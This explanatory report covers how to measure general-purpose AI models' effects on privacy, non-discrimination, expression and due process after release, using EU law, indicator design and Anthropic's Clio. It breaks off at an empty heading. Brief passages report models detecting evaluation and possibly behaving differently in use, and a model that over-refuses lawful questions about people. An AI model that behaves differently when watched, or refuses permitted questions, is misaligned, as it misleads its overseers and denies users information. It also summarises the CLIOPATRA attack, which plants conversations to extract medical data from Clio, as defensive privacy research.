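# Measuring the Effects of General-Purpose AI Models on People's Rights After Release

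## What a rights impact is and what can be seen after release

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text to process and produce language. The same model can hold a conversation, do calculations and reorganise a database, as Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) explains.

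A model's developer, the organisation that makes and releases it, does not choose most of the model's uses and hears of few of them in advance. A hospital may use the model to summarise patient notes, an employer may use it to rank job applicants, and a teenager may ask it about contraception. Each use can affect somebody's rights. A rights impact is a change, for better or worse, in how far people actually enjoy a right. To find such changes, someone has to gather evidence from the model's release until its withdrawal. EU law calls this post-market monitoring.

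### From developer to affected third party

Several organisations usually stand between a developer and the people its model affects. In *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) distinguish hosts, which make the model available from their servers, from application providers, which build products on it. Users come next, followed by the people affected by that use. A deployer is any organisation that uses the model in its own work or product, such as a company that builds a language tutor on it or a court that drafts letters with it. An affected third party is a person whose rights are at stake in someone else's use and who may never have used the model, such as an applicant whose CV a recruiter pastes into a chatbot.

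One company can fill several of these positions. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. The French developer Mistral offered its Mistral Large model through Microsoft's servers, and Duolingo built OpenAI's GPT-4 into a language course. The arrangement determines who holds the records. Hosts and application providers both receive what users type, but business customers expect confidentiality from their suppliers, and a developer may know little about how its model is used in another company's product.

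Usage records may be unavailable for an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If a cloud company runs the model, that company still processes usage data. If a law firm or a private person runs it on their own machine, the developer receives no usage data, and Stein and colleagues expect that collecting it from such small, scattered hosts would be difficult.

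Affected third parties are hard to track under any arrangement. A prompt may include their names, but a rejection letter or a lost benefit comes later and outside the software.

### Four rights

A United Nations taxonomy that Fortune (2024) described lists ten rights that generative AI may harm, including the rights to property and to work and the rights of the child. Four rights are most directly at stake when a model handles information about people, answers their questions or helps make decisions about them.

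**Privacy** is freedom from intrusion into one's private life, control over information about oneself, and room to express one's identity. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such freedoms, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with it. Amnesty International, citing the UN human rights office, notes that information can remain protected after someone has shared it in public. For example, if a woman wrote about her miscarriage on a forum, a developer trained a model on the forum's text, and the model repeats the story to her employer, she has lost privacy even though the story was already online.

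**Non-discrimination** entitles people to equal treatment whatever their race, sex, religion or similar characteristics. Discrimination is direct when someone treats a person worse because of such a characteristic, and indirect when a rule that looks neutral leaves a group worse off. In an example from Stein and colleagues, a recruiter who screens CVs with a language model may reject applicants because of their names. The UN convention on discrimination against women covers distinctions with the "effect or purpose" of impairing women's rights, so an investigator who can show the effect does not need to find a motive.

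**Expression** includes receiving information as well as sharing it. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, describes a right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A social media company that moderates posts with a language model may delete a lawful post in Amharic because the model mistranslated it. A chatbot that refuses to explain an opposition party's programme keeps information from the person who asked.

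**Due process** is a person's claim to a fair decision, with an explanation and a way to contest it. In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Officials of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to select them. According to the court ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*, they worked from abbreviated spreadsheet descriptions and a yes-or-no prompt asking whether each project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). An official then copied the chatbot's rationales into the spreadsheets that identified grants for termination. Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that the officials labelled an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the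 Soviet Union as DEI. The only reason given in one termination letter was that the Endowment was moving its funding "in a new direction" to further the president's agenda. The scholars who lost their money were affected third parties, because the government wrote the prompts.

### What states owe and what companies should do

Human rights law primarily binds states, which must respect rights, protect people from abuse by others, including companies, and take steps to enable people to exercise their rights. Treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on businesses, according to the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), so a company's liability depends largely on national law.

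The expectations that do apply to companies come from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They are not legally binding. Under them, every company should avoid infringing rights and address the harm it is involved in. What a company should do depends on whether it causes an adverse impact, contributes to one, or is directly linked to one through its products and business relationships. A developer whose chatbot gives out a stranger's home address would cause the impact. If the developer sold the model for ranking job applicants without checking how it treats different names, the developer would arguably contribute to any discrimination that followed. If an employer used the model to discriminate in violation of the developer's terms of use, the developer might be no more than linked to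 the impact, and it would be expected to use its leverage over the employer. People can dispute each of these classifications, and they will do so when a model has thousands of deployers.

The principles call for human rights due diligence, in which a company assesses actual and potential impacts, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. The process must cover risks to people, not just to the company, and must continue after launch because a product's uses and surroundings change. Tracking should draw on qualitative and quantitative indicators and on feedback from the people affected, though the principles don't specify which indicators to use. For general-purpose models, feedback is the harder requirement to meet because the developer usually doesn't know who the affected third parties are.

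Under the principles, good works do not offset a failure to respect rights. If a developer's chatbot helped tenants fight evictions but put applicants at a disadvantage, the developer cannot subtract the benefit from the harm. It has to count both groups separately.

### Interference and violation, risk and impact

An interference with a right is not necessarily a violation. Police who obtain a suspect's chatbot conversations under a warrant interfere with the suspect's privacy, but may do so lawfully. According to Amnesty International, international law permits such an interference only if a clear and precise law provides for it, it serves a legitimate aim such as public order, and it is necessary and proportionate to that aim. A discriminatory interference with privacy automatically fails this test. Restrictions on expression face a similar test.

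Measurement can establish that an interference happened, how often and to whom, but whether it amounts to a violation is a legal judgement. In the grants case, anyone with the spreadsheets could have counted the cancellations, but a court had to decide whether they were violations. In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon held that the government had violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE lacked authority to end the grants. She rejected the argument that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". The ruling did not rest on due process as such, so a tally of court findings would not record the case under that right, even though the case illustrates it well.

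Amnesty International, which campaigns on these questions, draws the much broader legal conclusion that generative AI products built on unlawful web scraping are incompatible with the right to privacy and that states should prohibit them. Its argument is about how companies gather training data. Amnesty does not estimate how many people have lost something since the products came out, or what they lost.

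In the United Nations guide of 2012, an adverse impact occurs when an action "removes or reduces" someone's ability to enjoy their rights. The impact is actual if it has happened or is happening, and potential if it may happen later. A company's human rights risks are its potential impacts. If a model rates identical CVs lower under some names, that is evidence of a risk. Evidence of an actual impact must also show that recruiters relied on those ratings and that applicants lost interviews as a result. A company responds to a risk by working to prevent harm, and to an actual impact by providing a remedy, which requires some idea of who was harmed.

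### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

Developers commonly test their models before release. These tests can reveal many risks, but they take place in controlled settings and use requests that the testers thought of. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several reasons why the results may not hold after release. A model can give different answers to the same input. Companies build models into larger software systems that the usual benchmarks do not measure. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

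Better testing before release would still not establish a model's effect on rights, because that effect depends on what people do with its answers. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that risks vary with the area and context of use. According to UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, the UN human rights office says they also vary with the state of the rule of law in a country. For example, a laboratory can measure how much a model marks down job applicants with certain names, but not how many recruiters will ask it for a ranking or how often they will overrule it, because that happens only after release.

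### What each source of evidence covers

After release, evidence comes from six main sources, and each reaches different links of the chain.

| Source | What it is | Links it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | A developer's records of conversations, feedback clicks and refusals | Users of the developer's own products and, in part, deployers | What later happened to third parties; privately run open-weight copies |
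| Tests of the live model | Requests that investigators send to the released model in order to compare its answers | The model and the products built on it | Whether anyone met with such treatment in real life |
| Individual reports | One person's account of a bad experience with a specific system | Users and third parties who noticed something wrong | People who do not know that a model played a part |
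| Incident databases and court records | Public catalogues of harmful events, mostly from news coverage, and the files of lawsuits | Deployers and third parties in cases that drew a journalist or a lawyer | Harm that makes no news |
| Researcher access | Outside researchers' study of a developer's data or model | The same links as the developer's own evidence, with an independent check | Whatever the developer does not hold |
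| Surveys | Questions to a sample of users or of the public | Users and third parties, whoever supplied the model | Effects that people cannot perceive |

Much depends on combining these sources, which Stein and colleagues call "interconnected" monitoring. Usage data might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems, and tests might show that one of those systems gives lower scores to applicants with certain names. An investigator can use the two findings together to decide which employers' decisions to examine, though neither proves that anyone missed out on a job.

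Joining records also puts people's rights at risk, because conversations contain personal data about users and the people they discuss. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats with AI would limit political freedom.

### Diffuse harm and the state of the field

A diffuse harm is too small or too hidden for anyone to recognise in a single case, but large when added up over many people. Suppose a model cuts the chance of an interview from 10% to 9% for applicants with certain names. If 200,000 of them apply in a year to employers who screen with it, 2,000 lose an interview. Each gets an ordinary rejection, as 90% of these applicants would have without the model's effect, so none has anything to report. A reviewer who reads the model's assessments one at a time will find them plausible. The loss appears only in a comparison across many cases.

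The evidence Rao and colleagues collected suggests that monitoring practice is poorly equipped for this. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a wider consortium. It also ran a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and the papers into themes. The result is a careful record of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how well monitoring works. The literature search stopped in June 2025.

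The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operational: whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service;
- human factors: how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of its outputs;
- security: where it is open to attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and guidelines;
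- large-scale impacts: whether properties with wide downstream effects promote "human flourishing".

Rights have no separate category, so a privacy leak could fall under security or compliance, and unequal treatment under human factors or large-scale impacts. The report also covers only the measurement of an AI system and the components immediately around it. It excludes societal indicators, so much of what happens to third parties is outside its scope.

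A prominent difficulty in all six categories is the lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop participant said. Others brought up the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. For rights, the easiest data to get are the developer's own conversation logs. These logs don't cover open-weight models, which participants described as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

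Rao and colleagues found that incident logs fail to capture large-scale impacts. They take up a question from Paeth and colleagues' work on incident databases, which is how a log can record harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level." An incident entry needs an event, and nobody noticed one in the 2,000 lost interviews. Participants also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and one asked how anyone would see whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events. The report lists that question among the open gaps and offers no method for closing it.

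## Choosing which effects to measure and how to count them

A developer cannot monitor every effect its model might have on people's rights, so it has to choose which effects to measure and how to count them. For the most capable models, EU law prescribes part of that choice.

### What EU law requires developers to look for

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its strictest duties concern models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a risk to be systemic. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that equal or surpass those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, public health, safety, public security, fundamental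 rights or society at large. The impact must also be able to spread widely along the value chain, meaning the companies from the developer to the maker of the final product. Under the working threshold given by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or elementary calculations.

The Act doesn't specify how a developer should look for such risks, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a procedure. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

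Signatories identify risks in two ways. In the first, a developer lists the risks its model could pose, starting from five types in Appendix 1.1, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. It also draws on a set of examples that includes privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, but not due process. The developer then decides whether each risk on its list is systemic.

The second route leaves no such decision to the developer. Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every signatory must assess:

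- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of what people believe or do.

None of these is a general risk to rights. The entry on manipulation comes closest, because it mentions damage to fundamental rights and the exploitation of people's protected characteristics.

The route affects what a developer has to monitor. Under the Code, monitoring after release is part of the analysis of each risk that the developer has identified. If a developer decides that unequal treatment of job applicants is not a systemic risk, the Code does not require it to keep monitoring for that effect. It would still have to report a serious breach of laws protecting fundamental rights by a set deadline, but only after becoming aware of the breach, and it may never notice a diffuse harm. Signatories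 must also use what they learn from monitoring when they next compile their list of risks, but this helps only with effects that somebody is already measuring.

### The monitoring methods in Measure 3.5

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, which covers post-market monitoring, signatories gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and about what its tools and setting allow it to do. They must consider eleven example methods but need not use any particular one.

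Four of the methods depend on people coming forward: user feedback, channels for reports (including anonymous ones), incident forms, and frequent talks with affected groups. Three bring in outside testers, through rewards for finding flaws, community-run evaluations, and support for independent research. Another three use what the developer can see: logs, which it analyses in ways that protect privacy, breaches of its terms of use, and features hidden from outsiders, such as a model's private reasoning. The last method is to watch software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use.

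A signatory that builds its own products on the model must monitor the model inside those products as well. It must also give some independent evaluators access to the model, on terms that protect the evaluators. A separate measure, 3.1, lists surveys and incident databases as examples of background research. Neither measure mentions deployers' records of their decisions, such as which applicants got an interview, though those records matter most for non-discrimination and due process.

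The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four mandatory risks. For other risks, including risks to people's rights, they may use different criteria if tiers do not fit. A signatory could therefore set a limit on how often a harm occurs, which suits discrimination or privacy leaks better than a capability threshold would.

### The dispute over optional rights risks

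Earlier versions of the Code gave rights less weight. The third draft listed discrimination and privacy as optional risks, which a developer would assess further only if it found them specific to high-impact capabilities. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, mainly objected that this discouraged developers from looking at rights at all.

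CDT and the drafters disagreed over the words "specific to". CDT understood the drafters to require a causal link between a risk and the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. Under that reading, if a leading model marks down job applicants with certain names and much weaker models do the same, the bias is not systemic, however many employers use the model. CDT argued that reach should count too, because companies build many products on the same few models, so an ordinary bias in one model is repeated across many products. It also pointed out that Recital 110, in the explanatory text before the Act's articles, mentions both discrimination and privacy.

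Both sides have a basis in the text, since the definition contains the words the drafters relied on and the recital names the risks they made optional. CDT added that some discrimination would meet even the narrow test. It cited research which found that larger models can understand African American English better and yet be more prejudiced against it. This is good evidence against excluding all discrimination, but it does not show that the test would cover a bias that stays the same or shrinks as models improve.

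The drafters also argued that other laws deal with these risks better, and CDT reviewed each of those laws. The AI Act's safeguards for rights mostly apply to finished systems, and a product built on a general-purpose model may fall outside the high-risk class they cover. Whether data protection law applies to a given model has to be assessed case by case. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of rights.

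Legislators have since postponed some of the protection the drafters had relied on. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The final Code partly addressed CDT's objection by making fundamental rights one of the five risk types that every signatory must consider. However, Appendix 1.2 still treats a link to high-impact capabilities as an essential feature of a systemic risk, and reach as only a "contributing" one. A developer must therefore consider discrimination but can still conclude that the risk is not systemic. Outsiders may never see its reasons, because signatories publish summaries of their risk reports only under limited conditions, which CSET regrets.

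### Who has signed and how enforcement stands

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the AI Act and must show in some other way that they comply. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

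On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained enforcement powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce that risk.

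So far the EU has focused mainly on security. Its first requests to AI developers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The questions on Article 55 may also cover rights, but only where a developer has identified a rights risk as systemic.

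The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that small can't do much measuring itself, so for now the evidence on rights will depend largely on what developers and outside researchers decide to count. Critics of the Code can press the point from a new position on the Act's Advisory Forum, which on 16 November elected a deputy director of CDT's European office as one of its two chairs.

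### Ranking effects by severity

Even a developer that puts rights on its list will find more possible effects than it can measure. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, offer a way to rank them. They start from the three factors by which companies assess risks under the UN Guiding Principles, and they add likelihood, following common practice among consultants in business and human rights:

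- **Scale** is how serious the harm is.
- **Scope** is how many people the harm affects, and whether it falls mainly on certain groups.
- **Likelihood** combines how often the model behaves badly at a task with how often people use it for that task.
- **Remediability** is how far someone can undo the harm afterwards.

Two examples show why all four are necessary. If a chatbot tells a violent man where his former wife now lives, the scale is extreme and nobody can undo the harm, but it affects few people and may be rare. If a model marks down CVs with certain names, each applicant's chance of an interview falls only slightly, but the scope is wide and the harm is hard to remedy because nobody knows who would have got an interview. A developer that looked only at scale would monitor the first effect and ignore the second. Raman and colleagues do not combine the ratings into a single score,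 which would hide such differences.

They tried the method on political journalism. During a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The researchers collected 14 news articles about the debate from outlets with different political leanings. They asked five models to write headlines for the articles, wording the request in 12 ways. To judge the effect on access to information, they sorted the headlines by how each handled the false claim. Overall, 53.3% said outright that it was false, 28.2% cast doubt on it indirectly, and 18.5% left it uncorrected.

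Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, leaving the claim uncorrected in 13.8% of its headlines, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, at 24.8%. The researchers then checked how often the uncorrected headlines named the people the claim targeted. Claude's referred to ethnicity most often, in 72.8% of cases, and GPT-4o's least often, in 51.9%. Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude makes the harm less likely but increases its scope.

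That conclusion depends on the denominator. The 72.8% is a share of Claude's uncorrected headlines, which were few. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 10% of all Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity. GPT-4o would have reached the same 10% if it had left 19% of its headlines uncorrected, which is close to the five-model average of 18.5%. The two models may therefore have been about equally harmful to Haitian residents.

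The researchers then rated the risks. For access to information, they rated scale and likelihood medium and scope high. They considered remediability limited because many people see a headline on social media and never see a correction. For freedom of thought, they tested whether the models changed the political slant of the original headlines. The models significantly amplified the slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. The researchers nevertheless rated the likelihood high, noting that the models also mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did. They set no thresholds for low, medium and high, so another team could rate the same results differently.

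The case study is useful mainly as a demonstration of the method. It has no figures on how many newsrooms let a model write headlines or how many people read them, so it can't fully measure likelihood or scope as defined. The team sorted most of the headlines with a keyword program that agreed with human reviewers 78.6% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The study also covers a single event in one language, and the researchers expect their metrics to need substantial changes for medicine, law or education.

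### One indicator for each right

Once a developer has chosen an effect to measure, the developer needs an indicator, which is a defined quantity with a numerator, a denominator and a comparison. The indicator has to refer to a particular use of the model. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can set one standard of fair outcomes for a general-purpose model, such as requiring every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of any other's, because fairness depends on the setting. They recommend that developers disclose who they supply their models to, so that others can study the effects in each setting. They also criticise the Code for prioritising serious incidents over the aggregate effects of bias.

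The table below gives one possible indicator for each of the four rights.

| Right and use | Numerator | Denominator | Comparison | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: questions about individuals | Answers that reveal private facts which the user did not supply | All answers to questions about a named private person | The previous version of the model | Secrets that users type in about other people; what users do with the answers |
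| Non-discrimination: screening of CVs | Applicants from one group who get an interview | All applicants from that group whose CVs the model assessed | The same rate for equally qualified applicants from other groups | People who were put off applying; employers who keep no records |
| Expression: questions about politics | Lawful questions that the model refuses or evades | All lawful questions on that subject | Equivalent questions about another party or in another language | Slanted answers; people who have stopped asking; posts that platforms delete with the model's help |
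| Due process: refusals of benefits | Refusals that come with a specific reason and a way to appeal | All refusals in which officials used the model | Refusals by the same office without the model | Whether the reason is true; whether appeals get a fair hearing |

A refusal rate shows unequal treatment only when compared with another refusal rate. A model's refusal of 2% of questions about an opposition party may reflect a general caution about politics, but if the model refuses only 0.2% of equivalent questions about the governing party, it is restricting access to information unevenly.

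Each numerator also depends on a judgement that someone has to write down before counting starts. For privacy, the developer must decide whether a village mayor is a private person, and whether a fact is still private after it has appeared on an obscure website. For expression, it must decide when a vague answer counts as evasion. To check a definition, the developer can have two reviewers label the same sample separately and see how often they agree. Raman and colleagues did this with headlines and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the reviewers often disagree, the definition needs revising, and a trend in the indicator may only reflect a change of reviewers.

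A developer can calculate the privacy and expression indicators for its own products, because its records contain the questions and answers. The other two depend on records that others hold. Employers have the records of who got an interview, and benefits offices have the letters they sent. The developer would have to obtain these records under contract or leave the measurement to the deployer. In the humanities grants case, counting the termination letters would have required the Endowment's files, because OpenAI's records could at most have contained the prompts and answers.

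### How the denominator changes the conclusion

The earlier example of CV screening, with more invented numbers, shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In January the recruiters' chatbot lowers the chance of an interview from 10% to 9% for each application from people with certain names. By July the developer has released a better version, which lowers the chance only to 9.2%, but more employers use the chatbot. The group has 40,000 applicants in both months. In January each applicant sends two applications to employers who use the chatbot, and in July each sends five.

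In January the group therefore loses 800 interviews, or 1% of its 80,000 applications. In July it loses 1,600, or 0.8% of 200,000. Over the same period, total conversations with the chatbot grow from 100 million to 400 million, and the number of recruiters who use it for screening grows from 4,000 to 8,000.

| Denominator | January | July | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 8 lost interviews per million | 4 per million | The harm has halved |
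| Users: recruiters who screen | 0.2 lost interviews each | 0.2 each | Nothing has changed |
| Decisions: the group's applications | 1.0% cost an interview | 0.8% | The harm has fallen by a fifth |
| People: applicants in the group | 2.0% lost at least one interview | 3.9% | The harm has almost doubled |

The last row counts people instead of interviews. If the model makes an applicant lose an interview with probability *p* on each application, and the applicant sends *n* applications, the chance of losing at least one interview is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the outcomes are independent. This is 1 − 0.99² = 2.0% for January, or about 800 people, and 1 − 0.992⁵ = 3.9% for July, or about 1,570 people. More people lose an interview in July, even though the new version is fairer on each application, because applicants now encounter the model more often.

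All four rows are arithmetically correct. The rate per application is the right one for judging whether the new version is an improvement, and by that measure it is. The rate per person comes closest to measuring a rights impact, because rights belong to people, and it shows that the group is worse off than in January. The rate per conversation is useful for neither purpose, because it fell only as a result of people holding many more conversations about other subjects, such as recipes and homework.

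Some of these rates are also harder to obtain than others. The developer can count conversations in its own logs and estimate how many recruiters it serves. To count lost interviews, it needs employers' records. For the last row, it would also have to recognise the same applicant at several employers, which creates a privacy problem. In this example, the easiest denominator to obtain also makes the harm look smallest, so a developer that publishes only a rate per conversation should expect to be asked how many people were harmed.

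The rate also depends on which group the developer divides by. If applicants with the affected names make up a tenth of all applicants, dividing by all applicants instead of by that group turns July's 3.9% into 0.39%. The conclusion can also depend on what the model is compared with. If this group had previously lost 1.5 interviews per hundred applications under human recruiters, the model would be an improvement in both months. That would be a good reason not to go back to the old method, but the applicants would still be losing interviews because of their names.

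### When the indicator improves and the right does not

An indicator is a proxy for a right, and it can fail to reflect how well that right is protected. This problem, called proxy failure, can happen without bad faith and becomes more likely once a company starts working towards a target for the indicator.

Sometimes a developer improves the behaviour it measures but causes harm elsewhere. Suppose it trains a model to refuse any question about a named person in order to reduce privacy leaks. Leaks fall, but the model now also refuses to tell a voter about a candidate's record, which harms freedom of expression. If the developer tracks only privacy, it will record a success. It would notice the problem if it also tracked refusals of lawful questions.

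In other cases the indicator measures something related to the quality of interest, but not the quality itself. For example, a developer might test how well its models understand African American English, see the score rise with each larger model, and report progress on equal treatment. But the dialect research that CDT cited found that prejudice against the dialect can grow at the same time. A comprehension test can't detect that, because a model may understand an applicant's sentence perfectly and still rate the applicant lower for using the dialect.

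An indicator can also improve because the people it should count have dropped out. Suppose a benefits office reverses 30 of 100 appealed refusals one year and 5 of 50 the next. The fall from 30% to 10% could mean that the office is making better decisions, or that people with good cases have given up because the office now sends long, confidently worded letters written with a model. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

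Raman and colleagues also warn in their headline study that metrics can favour what is easy to measure over what matters, and that a company may adopt them for public relations without changing anything. They want evaluators to treat metrics as a supplement to contact with affected communities.

The due process indicator in the table can be manipulated in this way because it counts refusals that come with a specific reason, and a language model can write such a reason for any decision in seconds. An office could raise its score to 100% by deciding first and generating the reasons afterwards. This is a realistic worry, since an official in the humanities grants case took rationales from ChatGPT. An auditor can guard against it by checking, for a sample of cases, whether the stated reason was on file before the decision and whether the official who signed the letter can explain that reason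 without the model.

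## Measuring from usage data without exposing users

A developer can measure some indicators of privacy and expression from its own records, but a person or a model has to read the conversations first. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs. If staff read those chats to look for privacy leaks, they could intrude on far more people than the leaks did. Several developers now have a language model read the conversations, and their analysts see only totals and short descriptions of groups of conversations.

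### How Clio works

The best-documented of these systems is Clio, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, explain its design. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Claude refuses lawful questions about politics. The analysis would go as follows:

1. The developer draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period, such as a million from one week.
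2. Clio extracts features, which Anthropic calls facets, from each conversation. Ordinary code counts the messages, and a model answers questions such as what the user wanted and whether Claude refused. The model's instructions tell it to leave out private information. If a man in Győr mentions his employer while asking about an opposition party's tax plan, the record should say only that someone asked in Hungarian about a party's tax policy and that Claude refused.
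3. Clio groups similar conversations. It converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with a similar meaning. An algorithm called k-means then picks a set number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. Clio discards any group, or cluster, that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. Without this rule, one person's chats could form a cluster of their own.
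5. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again under instructions to omit private information.
6. Another model checks each summary for private details, and Clio removes the clusters that fail.

The analyst then sees a map of clusters, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones, and can colour it by the share of refusals. If Claude refused many questions about one party, that cluster would stand out, even if nobody had thought to test for it. Anthropic has used Clio in this way to find conversations that its safety filters flagged without good reason. It also found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

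### What the validation covers

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations, graded how much private information remained after each step, and found none in the final clusters. Their broad definition of private information covered details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

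The 94% figure applies only to topics, but someone studying rights usually needs a judgement about behaviour, such as whether a refusal was justified. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns against citing the published accuracy figures for such judgements, because the original tests did not cover them.

The appendix also describes how Clio can exaggerate harm. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", the model will find a fault every time. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a correct answer given without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends counting with a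 classifier, a model that sorts conversations into fixed categories, and then using clusters to see what each category contains.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to catch. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) explains that results depend on how the question is worded, and that nobody can read the underlying conversations to check whether the model misunderstood it. Outside researchers in a pilot programme therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

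### How private the summaries are

Clio's privacy depends on a series of imperfect filters, and a determined attacker may get through all of them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real public chats. The attacker knew a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the pool. The attacker recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false results. The model that checks for private details missed major leaks.

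Anthropic reached a more reassuring conclusion in August 2026, after commissioning an audit of the clusters from its pilot programme. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the clusters and found none. Anthropic had considered planted conversations but judged them impractical, because an attacker would not know the sampling period or research question in advance and the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn those details. They also cite claims that malicious actors already send Claude huge numbers of conversations.

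The auditors examined finished clusters, while Annamalai and colleagues attacked the process that produces them. Their test also placed the target's conversation in the pool every time, whereas Anthropic analyses a small random sample, so 65% is not an ordinary Claude user's risk. The test does show that the filters can fail together. A developer that publishes clusters is therefore relying on the attack being too much trouble to carry out, which becomes less certain as more people learn how each study works.

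### A formal guarantee and its price

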